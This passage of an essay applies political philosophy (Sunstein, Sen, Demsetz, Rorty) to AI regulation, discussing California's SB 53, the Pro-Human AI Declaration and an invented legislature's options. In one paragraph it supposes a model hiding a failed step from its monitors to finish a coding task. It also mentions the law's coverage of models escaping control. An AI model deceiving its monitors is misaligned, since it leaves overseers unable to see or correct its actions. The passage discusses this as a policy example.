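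A modus vivendi is a truce that each party keeps only as long as the truce serves its interests. The liberty party might dislike the reporting rule but vote for it out of fear that the others will otherwise pass T, which would let a public body block a model. The others might settle for the rule because they are a few votes short of passing T. If either side gained enough seats at the next election, it would abandon the deal.

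On the day of the vote, an observer might not be able to tell which kind of agreement the parties had reached. If it was a modus vivendi, that would become clear when power shifted. The observer could learn how much theory the parties shared when a new question came up, such as whether developers must also notify the victims of an incident. Parties with an overlapping consensus could reason from their principle, which rather favours telling the victims, but parties who had agreed only on the 15-day rule would have to negotiate again.

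An incompletely theorized agreement can also be a modus vivendi, because the first term describes how little theory the parties share and the second describes why they keep to the agreement. People who share no theory may all sincerely think a rule is right, or they may all be waiting for a chance to repeal it. If supporters with very different outlooks each think the rule is right, that helps justify it, whereas a truce shows only that nobody expects to gain by breaking the rule yet.

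### A proposal for AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to a division among people who wanted to regulate AI. Some worried about existing harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others about more capable future systems that might threaten whole societies. Stix and Maas thought both camps would have more influence if they proposed policies together.

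The argument is partly historical. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems stayed largely in agreement on concrete policy goals, and they helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably missed a chance to shape policy. But a few selected cases can't show that unity determined the outcomes, and the American and Soviet governments had other reasons to sign an arms treaty.

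Stix and Maas set two conditions for using an incompletely theorized agreement. The underlying disagreement should look too hard to resolve soon, and people should share a practical problem that they urgently need to deal with. The two camps could then cooperate, for example, on norms for publishing research that others might misuse, or on rules for military AI. Both could also oppose the use of AI to shape citizens' opinions without accountability. One camp might object to the manipulation itself, while the other might fear that it would someday let one generation impose its values on all later ones.

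Stix and Maas acknowledge drawbacks to such agreements. People who haven't examined why they agree don't know where their agreement will break down. A quick agreement may also cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to a better policy, so Stix and Maas consider it a stopgap. A careless agreement may be too vague to guide anyone. They contrast the statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which any company can endorse without changing what it does, with a certification scheme that specifies safety tests a product can fail.

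They also admit that their proposal takes a side, since it assumes that AI policy is urgent and that further argument won't settle the dispute soon. The citizen who doubts the danger could reasonably deny that AI policy is urgent.

The proposal received some early notice in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), which carried a summary, although Stix and Maas wrote it themselves. The two camps have since worked together as the paper recommended, which is a better sign, though the groups involved may never have read it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of a California bill, lists Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media and the state's federation of labour unions as supporters, along with the Existential Risk Observatory and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

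### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A much wider coalition formed in 2026 around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer technology away from extreme risks. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans, and that the institute announced it on March 4. The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed it.

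They came for different reasons. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies objects to a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, worries about harm to children, job losses, and the concentration of power in a few billionaires and their machines.

None of the companies that build frontier models signed. This is unsurprising, since the preamble describes a corporate race to replace human beings and one of the principles denies AI companies "undue influence over rules that govern them". It is reasonable to keep a regulated industry from writing its own rules, but the absence of the firms that would have to obey the agreement made it easier to reach and less impressive.

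The declaration contains 33 principles, and some are severe. The signatories would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, as well as "strong public buy-in". They want independent reviewers to examine highly autonomous systems before development when it is not obvious that people could control them. They also want an off-switch for every powerful system, tests of chatbots for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. In the invented legislature's terms, they want P and much of T and R.

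This is mostly agreement on general principles, though it looks like agreement on a very demanding constraint. The signatories endorse only the "spirit" of the text. One of them, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they can become policy. Stix and Maas had warned that such agreements can hide disagreements without leading to any particular policy.

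Suppose, for example, that scientists come to agree that superintelligence would be safe and controllable. A signatory to the proposed ban who feared only a loss of control would no longer have a reason to support it. Another, who thinks machines should never take over human work, would still have the same reason and could say that the public had not yet bought in. Because the ban's text doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, both could claim to be following it.

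### What the poll asked

The Future of Life Institute also polled 1,004 likely US voters on February 19 and 20 (*New Poll*, 2026). In that poll, 80% preferred a statement in favour of human control and corporate accountability, while 10% preferred one in favour of fast development with few rules. Both Harris voters (89%) and Trump voters (73%) preferred the first statement. Of all respondents, 69% agreed that the law should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and 9% disagreed.

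Sampling error can't explain the 70-point gap between 80% and 10%. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, which is wider than the roughly 3 points expected from a simple random sample of that size, probably because of the weighting.

The wording of the statements is a more serious problem. The winning statement also included strong privacy rights, protection for children and relationships, and limits on the concentration of power, so someone who cared only about chatbots that befriend children would probably have chosen it. The losing statement mentioned speed, markets and avoiding heavy rules, but not the usual reasons for wanting speed, such as new medicines, higher incomes or competition with China. People who want moderate rules and fairly fast progress had no statement to choose.

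The question about superintelligence didn't mention any drawback of a ban either. It also combined a scientific condition with a requirement for strong public support, so nobody can tell how many respondents would have accepted one without the other. Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements put to them, especially on subjects they have thought little about.

The institute that sponsored the poll had an interest in the result, since it organised the declaration and was running an advertising campaign of up to $8 million for AI regulation. The poll is still decent evidence that few voters of either party want companies to develop AI quickly with little regulation, but it is weak evidence that 69% of American voters would vote for P after hearing from a patient who might die waiting for a treatment.

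### How California passed a weaker law

California's legislators had to agree on a statute, and they needed two attempts to get one signed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their first bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

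California legislators gave different reasons for SB 1047 and SB 53. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy in a database of AI laws, opens with a few findings about the benefits of AI, the danger that it could help create weapons of mass destruction, and the state's duty to secure the benefits while avoiding the worst risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has about four times as many findings. These also cover catastrophe, including the loss of control over AI systems, but they add public trust, competition, accountability, consumer protection and the need for better evidence. A legislator who cared about any one of these could find a reason to vote yes without accepting the others.

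The definition of catastrophic harm changed too, along with much else.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, or other grave harms of similar severity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Allowed, with a published report |
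| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down their models fully | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 doubled the financial threshold, required the harm to come from a single incident, and dropped the open-ended category of other grave harms. But it also widened the definition to include a model that escapes the control of its developer or user, and cyberattacks on targets other than critical infrastructure.

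The votes don't show that a narrower idea of harm won more support. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1. It passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, but the senators were voting on a different bill. *SB 53* (2025), a later legislative analysis, attributes the transparency act itself to Assembly amendments of September 5.

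Newsom's veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints, doesn't support the conclusion either. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of the models it covered. He also wanted rules based on evidence. SB 53 partly met that demand by following the advice of a group of experts he had appointed. But it kept a high computing threshold and placed its main duties on large companies, so his first objection applied to it almost as much. Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, pointed this out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of powerful models.

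SB 53's lighter duties are a better explanation. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for avoiding "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued that without the law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That reason is both moral and commercial, since Anthropic already made such disclosures and the law would require its rivals to make them too.

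Like the Sentencing Commission, California's legislators found agreement by turning existing practice into a rule. Sunstein noted that the judges whose past sentences the commission averaged may have been ignorant or prejudiced. SB 53 has the same weakness, because the developers whose safety plans it was modeled on may have been too lax.

To meet objections, the legislators also made concessions that don't appear in the definition of harm. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and withdrew whistleblower protection from contractors. In *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the Center for AI Safety called the result a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 because enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's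 suspicions. Several trade associations remained opposed despite these concessions, though some may not have had time to respond to the last amendments.

Stronger rules can follow a weak agreement. Illinois included annual audits in the law it passed the year after California passed SB 53. SB 53 was a useful stopgap if it made that easier by getting developers and legislators used to regulation, but it may have delayed something better if it let California's legislators feel that they had dealt with the problem.

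### Living together without agreeing

The trade associations lost, but their members still have to obey SB 53. This is consistent with the view of Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They reject the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would converge on the same values. Deep disagreements have persisted among educated and informed people, yet societies have held together because courts, legislatures, social norms and habits of compromise let people manage their conflicts without violence.

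A rule can last even if many people dislike it. Someone who loses in court may accept the ruling because she respects the procedure, or because she fears the police. A powerful group may uphold a system that benefits it, while everyone else goes along with it out of habit. Sunstein looks for people who accept the same rule for different reasons. Leibo and colleagues need even less agreement, because they allow that many people only behave as if they accepted the rule.

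This account of how societies stay stable is persuasive, but stability doesn't justify a rule. Leibo and colleagues mention that the US government used force to desegregate schools. Southern states had also used force to keep them segregated, and that arrangement was stable for decades. Leibo and colleagues could reply that they want to spread power across many authorities so that no group can dominate the rest. That ideal is attractive, but it is a moral one, and people who believe in a fixed social hierarchy reject it.

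Leibo and colleagues also think that societies developed their institutions through trial and error. Trial and error, like Thierer's permissionless innovation, works only where people can repair the damage afterwards. Leibo and colleagues take catastrophic risks seriously, and they answer that managing AI carefully will require stable societies. This is surely right, but a stable society could still be careless about AI.

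Their doubts about the difference between facts and opinions are less convincing. They treat standards of evidence as norms that vary between cultures, much like standards of politeness. But what a model can do doesn't depend on who is asking, even though people differ in what evidence they will accept. They grant that better information could settle some disputes, and these may include disputes about what models can do.

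Leibo and colleagues also argue that a shared goal is not enough. Almost everyone wants to prevent human extinction, but to turn that wish into policy, they have to decide which near-term sacrifices are acceptable, which parts of human life are most important to preserve, and whose idea of a good future to use. Some people may then wait for others to commit first. Once a policy exists, each company or country is tempted to rely on others' precautions without taking its own.

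### Where agreement on words gives out

People who agree on a rule for different reasons will often interpret it differently. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Suppose a model hides a failed step from its monitors so that it can finish a coding task. An engineer who thinks AI escape is a fantasy would see this as a bug, while a colleague who fears extinction would see it as a warning. They can both support the law and still disagree about whether the company must report the incident within 15 days.

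Legislators can reduce this problem by writing more precise rules. Sunstein observes that people can agree on what a speed limit of 60 miles per hour means even if they agree on little else. SB 53 could have required a report whenever a model disabled its monitoring software. But a precise rule may cover the wrong cases, and developers can learn to avoid it. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is precise, but legislators were unsure enough about it to have the state's Department of Technology recommend every year whether to change it.

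Agreement can also fail when legislators have to fund what they agreed on. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would help university researchers study AI without depending on the large companies. The idea is easy to support, but planning begins only "upon appropriation", so legislators agreed on the project before agreeing to pay for it. A legislator who wanted better safety research and one who wanted jobs in California could both vote for the provision, but they might not both vote to fund it with money taken from schools.

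Other agreements fail because people have to give up one thing to get another. A privacy group might support adding SB 53 to California's existing laws but oppose the same text in Congress if it replaced every state's AI laws. ARI objects to SB 53 specifically as a federal standard. Under the Senate draft, people who support both federal safety rules and state consumer protection would face a similar choice.

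The signatories of the declaration would face such choices among their own principles. They oppose AI monopolies, and they want independent review of some systems before development begins. Large companies can afford review more easily than small ones, so a strict review could strengthen the companies the signatories distrust. The signatories have agreed on both principles but not on which should give way when the two conflict. A union leader might accept stronger large companies for the sake of safety, while a conservative who mainly fears concentrated power might not.

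### When most people agree and are wrong

Sunstein accepts that a rule can be bad even when people agree on it. He imagines a law banning everyone under twenty from working, which would be unjust and inefficient even if people agreed completely on what it meant. He also recalls that lawyers once took for granted that regulating homosexual conduct was like regulating incest, a comparison that was sharply contested by 1994. The earlier agreement was wide, but the people it harmed had little part in it.

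Agreement among people with different outlooks is some evidence in a rule's favor. If a union, a church and a libertarian all support R, it is less likely that R merely serves one of their creeds. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if all three rely on the same factual belief. If the four parties in the invented legislature are wrong about what tests can catch, three of them will still prefer T to N, and the differences in their values won't correct the mistake.

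Some of the people affected never get a chance to object. A farmer in Chad cannot vote in California and could not have joined a poll of likely American voters, and people not yet born depend on whoever chooses to speak for them.

AI systems may eventually belong on this list too. The declaration's signatories agree that no AI system should have legal personhood, but denying it would be a serious wrong if some future system could suffer and had interests that deserved protection. They partly anticipate this by adding that developers should not build systems that deserve personhood. However, a developer might build one by accident, and a unanimous vote among humans would not show that it had no claim to protection.

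## Can policies be compared without agreeing on an ideal?

The four parties in the invented legislature would each design a different AI policy if they could start from scratch. But all four think R (the duty to publish safety plans and report incidents) is better than N (no special rule). The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that people can act on judgments like this one without first agreeing on what a perfect policy or society would be.

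### Pictures and mountains

Many political philosophers, including Rawls, begin by asking what a perfectly just society would look like. Sen thinks this does little to help people choose between actual policies. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) quotes his claim that identifying fully just arrangements is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making such choices.

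In a lecture called *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) argues that people can compare two options without knowing the best one, and that knowing the best one may not help. A person can judge a Picasso against a Dalí without having any idea of the perfect picture. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world doesn't help anyone work out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley. Sen also compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with an imagined version that had solved only that problem. Neither is perfectly just, but it is easy to see that the second is more just.

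An agreed ideal would not be enough either, because policies fall short of it in different ways. Suppose all four parties agreed that ideal rules would keep every dangerous model from the public and delay no harmless one. R would let some dangerous models through, while T, under which a public body tests models and can block them, would delay harmless ones. To judge which policy is closer to the ideal, the parties would have to decide how many days of delay to accept for each dangerous model caught, which the ideal doesn't specify.

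Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, grants that to choose among real options, people need only be able to order them from less just to more. Sen thinks an order with gaps is often enough.

### What the four parties agree on

A partial ordering ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) describes a man named Ashraf who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people somewhere else, but not both. However carefully he thinks, Ashraf may be unable to say that either choice is at least as good as the other. But he is sure that losing Nineveh would be better than losing all of Iraq, so he can choose sensibly even though his ranking is incomplete.

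The same idea works for a group whose members rank options differently. Sen gives special status to the comparisons on which everyone involved agrees, so one option outranks another if everyone ranks it higher. The four parties' rankings give six pairs of options to check.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| R or N | All four | Nobody |
| T or N | Welfare, future generations, dignity | Liberty |
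| T or R | Welfare, future generations, dignity | Liberty |
| P or N | Future generations, dignity | Liberty, welfare |
| P or R | Future generations, dignity | Liberty, welfare |
| T or P | Liberty, welfare, dignity | Future generations |

The parties agree only that R is better than N. This rules out N, since the legislature could do something that everyone considers better, but it doesn't rule out R, T or P (the ban on superintelligence). Sen calls an option "maximal" if no available option is better, and "optimal" if it is at least as good as every other. R, T and P are all maximal here, but none is optimal.

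Sen thinks it is reasonable to choose a maximal option when no optimal one exists. His example is Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better. A legislature that keeps N while it argues about which of R, T and P is best makes much the same mistake, because N is the only option that everyone agrees is worse than another.

Gaus's test for public justification left only R, because it let the liberty party block T just by preferring N. Sen's comparison treats N the same as the other three options, and N loses to R.

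This makes Sen's approach less favorable to supporters of the status quo, but also less protective, since it doesn't rule out a ban (P) even though two parties rank it last. It also doesn't show that T is better than N, because the liberty party denies this. A legislature that chose T could truthfully tell the liberty party that N was a poor choice while R was available, but it couldn't truthfully say that the party had any reason to welcome T.

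Some gaps in a ranking may close with time. Sen distinguishes incompleteness that remains after all possible reasoning from tentative incompleteness, which arises because people still lack information. The four parties share their factual beliefs, so better evidence about testing would not necessarily persuade the liberty party to accept T. Real legislators also disagree about the facts, and some who oppose T might accept it if they saw a testing body catch dangerous models without delaying many safe ones.

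### Real regulators and real markets

A comparison of policies is only as reliable as its description of each option. The economist Harold Demsetz made this point in a 1969 reply to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that free enterprise would invest too little in invention, and that for the best results the government or another nonprofit agency would have to pay for research. Demsetz objected that Arrow had found a fault in the market without checking whether a government would do better. Arrow mentioned some problems with government funding at the end of his paper, but they didn't change his verdict on the market.

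Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" because it compares an existing institution with an ideal one. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other instead. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first contestant and then gives the second the prize without seeing her skate.

Demsetz also accused Arrow of assuming that remedies are free and that people could be different from how they are. Supporters of T can make all of these mistakes. If a developer released a dangerous model under R, that would show R had failed, but not that a government tester would have noticed the danger. Testing takes months and skilled staff, and the officials would have ordinary human motives. Demsetz observed that government employees avoid risk as much as anyone, and that politicians passed up improvements to the postal service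 because they feared the political consequences of layoffs. An official will be notorious if she approves a model that helps kill thousands of people, but nobody will blame her for patients who die because she blocked a model that would have found a cure.

Regulators can also end up protecting the companies they oversee. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* mentions Demsetz's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency that restricted entry by new airlines. A body that tests frontier models could similarly make it harder for new developers to enter the market.

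Opponents of T make the same kind of mistake when they compare a clumsy agency with a market in which customers spot dangerous models, insurers price the risk correctly and courts make careless developers pay. Real customers can't inspect a model before its release, and a court can't collect more than a company owns. Demsetz's rule counts equally against a defender of N who has never described how ordinary law would deal with a catastrophe.

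By Demsetz's reasoning, an imperfection proves neither success nor failure until someone has examined the alternatives. The Fraser Institute, which favours free markets, applies this rule unevenly in its chapter. It calls the absence of certain markets for trading risk a "market success", because running them would have cost more than they were worth. But it treats the existence of farm subsidies as evidence that government is inefficient, without asking whether any real political system would have avoided them.

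His rule is also harder to follow when one of the alternatives doesn't exist yet. California already has a version of R, so legislators can study it. Nobody has years of experience with a body that tests frontier models and can block them, so any description of T is partly a forecast. Excluding T for that reason would be unreasonable, since no one could then propose a new institution. It makes more sense to assume T would have the faults other regulators have had, and see whether it still looks better.

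### Ball's case for modest regulation

The argument of Dean Ball, who wrote with Ramakrishnan about regulating companies rather than models, depends heavily on what he compares regulation with. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". He is sceptical that AI threatens human survival, and he rejects pauses and bans. But he wants the state to manage catastrophic risks, by which he means extreme damage from people misusing AI.

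He has four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, defending people against them is one of the main purposes of a state, and companies have too little incentive to prevent them. If someone used an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, the company, which he values at $800 billion, could pay for less than a sixth of it. His last reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the state will get involved anyway. He expects national-security officials to try to take control of frontier AI and keep it from the public once they understand what it can do, so he would rather give the state a narrow role now.

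The last two reasons compare regulation with different alternatives. To show that regulation is better than the market, Ball has to show that it would make catastrophes less likely, but to show that it is better than a future state monopoly, he only has to show that it would keep the state from taking over. It might do that even if it made nobody much safer. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants rules that are somewhat useful for safety and give governments "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control". If governments felt in control, their security agencies might not take over, but that feeling wouldn't prevent a catastrophe such as a cyberattack.

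Ball's forecast matters most for people who would otherwise prefer no rule. Suppose a stricter libertarian party joins the legislature and ranks N above R. The parties no longer agree about any pair, so comparison rules nothing out. Now suppose N would last only a year or two before turning into E, where officials can block any model without publishing their reasons. The stricter libertarians dislike E more than R, so if they believe the forecast, they have good reason to join the others in supporting R. They might also dislike E more than T, as the other parties do, in which case the forecast supports T as well as R.

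Federal officials held back particular models in June 2026, which supports one part of the forecast, that the government won't leave frontier developers alone for long. But California had already passed SB 53, so a modest law doesn't reliably prevent heavier intervention. Ball could answer that a state law does little to reassure national-security officials. His own view that regulation builds up over time, like brush in a forest, is more awkward for his argument. If he's right, R might grow into the control he fears, and a libertarian who wants to avoid that would have to ask whether R or N leads there sooner.

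The comparator also matters for Ball's preferred scheme. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Joining would be voluntary, so a developer could stay out if it expected the scheme to leave it worse off than it is now. A hospital that hackers attacked with a certified model would not have had that choice. Compared with a legal system in which it could have tried to sue the developer, the hospital is better off only if certification prevents enough attacks to make up for losing that option.

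### Rorty on doing without foundations

Ball calls himself both a libertarian and a conservative, says the two outlooks are irreconcilable, and recommends a policy anyway. The American philosopher Richard Rorty would have seen nothing wrong with that. He argues in *Democracy and philosophy* (2007) that political institutions don't need a philosophical foundation.

Rorty says the revolutionaries of the eighteenth century appealed to self-evident principles because they had few successful democracies to point to. People now have two centuries of experience. He imagines asking Americans after the bitter election of 2004 why they accept constitutional government. He thinks supporters of either candidate would talk about history, and would agree with Winston Churchill that democracy is the worst form of government apart from all the others people have tried. Churchill's defence compares governments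 without saying what an ideal one would be. Rorty thinks moral knowledge comes mostly from "making experiments and seeing how they work out". He counts votes for women as an experiment that has worked well and central control of the economy as one that hasn't.

Rorty goes further than Sen. Sen thinks people can compare policies without a theory of perfect justice, but he allows that moral claims may be correct or incorrect, and he expects people to defend theirs with reasons. Rorty denies that there is any standard outside history for judging a society. He thinks democracy is better than rule by priests, but he wouldn't try to prove it to a believer in theocracy who wasn't convinced by the historical record.

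The philosopher Egyed (2007) calls this radical relativism in *We anti-foundationalists*. He agrees that nobody will find permanent foundations, but he thinks people can give their views coherent foundations for the time being and revise them later. In *A rejoinder to Béla Egyed*, Rorty (2007) answers that retreating to principles produces an "irresolvable clash of abstractions" when people could instead consider what different policies would do. He thinks histories and novels about same-sex couples have changed more minds about marriage than any argument between utilitarians and natural-law theorists.

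Rorty is probably right about how people change their minds. A legislator may learn more about T from a patient waiting for a treatment, or from an engineer whose tests missed something, than from a theory of justice. But his method favours people whose stories someone can tell. People who will never be born have no life stories, so the party devoted to future generations needs an abstract argument more than the others do. History is also much more informative about R than about P. Governments have long made companies disclose risks, but nobody has experience of superintelligence, or of banning it.

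### Better by what standard?

Rorty's verdict that votes for women have "worked well" assumes some idea of what it means for a policy to work. A review in La Vie des idées makes a similar objection to Sen's analogy with mountains. People agree to compare mountains by height, but they disagree about whether to measure justice by liberty, collective happiness or something else, so they have no agreed scale for ranking policies.

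Comparison does need standards, as the objection says, but it doesn't need a single standard that everyone accepts. The liberty and welfare parties both prefer R to N, each by its own standard, without settling which standard is right. When the parties rank two policies differently, as with R and T, Sen leaves the pair unranked. One could try to rank such pairs by converting every consideration into a common unit such as money, but the parties would then have to agree on the conversion rates.

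It is harder to decide which outlooks to include. Each added outlook can remove a judgment from the shared ranking, and adding the stricter libertarians removed the only one. Sen wants each person to take account of other people's reasoning and to be as impartial as possible. He quotes a character in Shakespeare's *King John* who plans to condemn the rich while he is a beggar and beggary once he is rich. A developer who prefers N only because R would cost it money fails Sen's test. But a sincere libertarian passes it, and Sen would then have to accept that the parties agree on nothing.

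### Who writes the list of options?

N loses only because R is available. Without R, the legislature would choose among N, T and P. People disagree about how to order each pair of these, so N would be maximal again. A committee chair could therefore save N by keeping R off the agenda, without changing anybody's mind.

Adding options is less dangerous in one respect. Adding a badly designed rule can't bring N back, because everyone still prefers R to N. An obvious remedy is to let every party add options, which makes it hard for anyone to win by omission. But this allows another form of Demsetz's nirvana. Suppose somebody adds a test that takes an hour, costs nothing and catches every dangerous model. All four parties might prefer it to R, T and P, so an option that nobody can carry out would eliminate all the feasible ones.

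Somebody has to decide which options are realistic, and the decision is rarely just technical. In his 2025 paper, Ball dismisses absolute control over all AI development as "not an option on the table", partly because the technology spreads so fast. A ban on superintelligence alone is narrower, and its supporters would object if it were dismissed on the same grounds. Whether governments could enforce such a ban depends partly on computer chips and inspections, but also on how many people are willing to support it, so if everyone calls it unrealistic, it will be harder to enforce.

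The best protection is probably to make people state and defend their list. A legislator who says that R is better than the alternative should say which alternative, how likely it is, and why T or P is missing. Opponents can then dispute the forecast, which is easier than disputing an unstated assumption.

### Small steps and high peaks

In *Sen on Justice and Rights*, Kamm observes that Sen claims not to need a theory of an ideal and also doesn't recommend pursuing one. A person could agree that the theory is unnecessary and still think it is a mistake to aim only at the next improvement.

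The philosopher A. John Simmons makes this objection in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*. A hiker who always walks uphill may end up on top of a foothill and have to go back down to reach the summit. Simmons thinks that a reform can likewise reduce one injustice but set back the effort to achieve justice overall, and that people need some idea of the overall goal to know whether it does. The Niskanen Center's *Political idealism leads us astray* calls the approach he criticises the "just go up" rule.

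Gaus (2018) uses a simple model to show how the problem arises. A society has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible arrangements. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and the market handles the other three. A certain kind of socialist gives this arrangement 50 points for justice. Her ideal, worth 100, leaves private goods to the market and puts the other three to a vote.

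She could move towards her ideal by letting people vote on public goods. But incomes would still come from the market, so rich people might dominate the vote, and justice would fall to 40. Or she could have a bureaucracy set incomes, which would raise justice to 60 but take society further from the self-government she wants. She has to choose between a sure improvement and a step towards the ideal, which Gaus calls "The Choice". He argues that this choice becomes almost inevitable as there are more institutions and they affect one another more. With ten areas to organise, there would be 59,049 possible arrangements.

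Frontier AI regulation may contain a valley of this kind. A new testing body would start with few experts and no track record, and for some years it might delay safe models and miss dangerous ones. T could therefore be worse than R at first, even if an experienced body would be much better than R. If so, a legislature that accepted only immediate improvements would never create the testing body.

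Gaus accepts that The Choice is real, but he usually sides with Sen. People understand arrangements close to their own fairly well and distant ones badly. The socialist's 100 points are a guess about a society unlike any she has lived in, and she would almost certainly revise that guess if she got halfway there. It is therefore risky for her to accept a certain loss now in pursuit of that society.

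This reply is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because AI changes even when the law doesn't. R may work well with present models and badly with those of five years from now, so its effects are hard to predict too. A better reply is that people can compare sequences of policies as well as single policies. If passing R would make it harder to pass T later, the dignity party should count that among R's consequences when it ranks the two. The legislature could compare "R for good" with "R now and T in three years" and "T now". These comparisons don't require a theory of perfect AI policy, although the parties will think of better sequences if they have some idea of what they would eventually like.

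### Voting a wrong up or down

In *Proceduralism, Pragmatism, and Postmodernity*, the historian John Patrick Diggins (2000) describes a conference session at Yale at which every panellist agreed that democracy needs no foundations. He says he would have disagreed because of slavery. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas debated whether slavery should spread to the western territories. Douglas wanted to let the settlers decide. Lincoln answered that a man could be neutral if he saw nothing wrong with slavery, but that nobody could logically say he didn't "care whether a wrong is voted up or down".

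The example of slavery is a serious problem for a ranking that needs everyone's agreement. If the slaveholders' outlook counts, such a ranking can never place freedom above slavery, however many people prefer freedom. A compromise that suited everyone who negotiated it could also have left the enslaved people, who had no part in the negotiations, still enslaved.

Sen has a good answer to part of this. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to end slavery, though Smith would probably have given markets a larger place in the society that followed. They could be certain that slavery was wrong without agreeing on what an ideal society would look like. Lincoln likewise needed a firm moral judgment about slavery, but not a theory of the ideal society. Sen could add that the slaveholders' ranking fails his demand for impartiality. That may well be true, but then the abolitionists' case rested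 on more than a comparison everyone accepted, because they also judged that some people's disagreement should not count.

Rorty would point out that principles had not done much for enslaved people either. Jefferson declared that all men are created equal, but slavery ended only after almost ninety years and a civil war. Rorty gives much of the credit for America's later progress to free speech and a free press, which forced white men to consider what they were doing to others. Diggins could reply that people who consider what they are doing still have to recognise that it is wrong, and that Douglas had heard the same facts as Lincoln without reaching the same conclusion.

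People on opposite sides of the AI debate could both use Lincoln's line. Someone who thinks developers are gambling with everyone's lives may feel that R only requires them to file a report first. Someone who expects AI to cure her child's disease may feel the same horror at P. Slavery was a clearer case than either, because anyone could see the victims and nobody had to estimate how likely they were to suffer.

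A person can accept a limited improvement and still condemn the wrong that remains, as Lincoln did at the time. He opposed slavery's spread to the territories but said he had no intention of interfering with it in the states where it already existed. He thought this was better than letting it spread, and he continued to call slavery wrong in both places. Likewise, the party devoted to future generations could vote for R and still tell the legislature that it had not done nearly enough.

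## Does cost-benefit analysis avoid the dispute about values?

The four parties could rank R against T more easily if they measured deaths, delays and compliance costs in the same unit. American agencies have done this with money for decades. They must weigh the costs and benefits of every major regulation, and they use a standard dollar figure for preventing a death. The method is attractive when people disagree about values, because it starts from what they already pay to be safer. But two recent analyses that give no weight to future generations reach quite different conclusions. One supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes, while the other often supports building superintelligence soon, even at a high risk of extinction.

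### The price of a small risk

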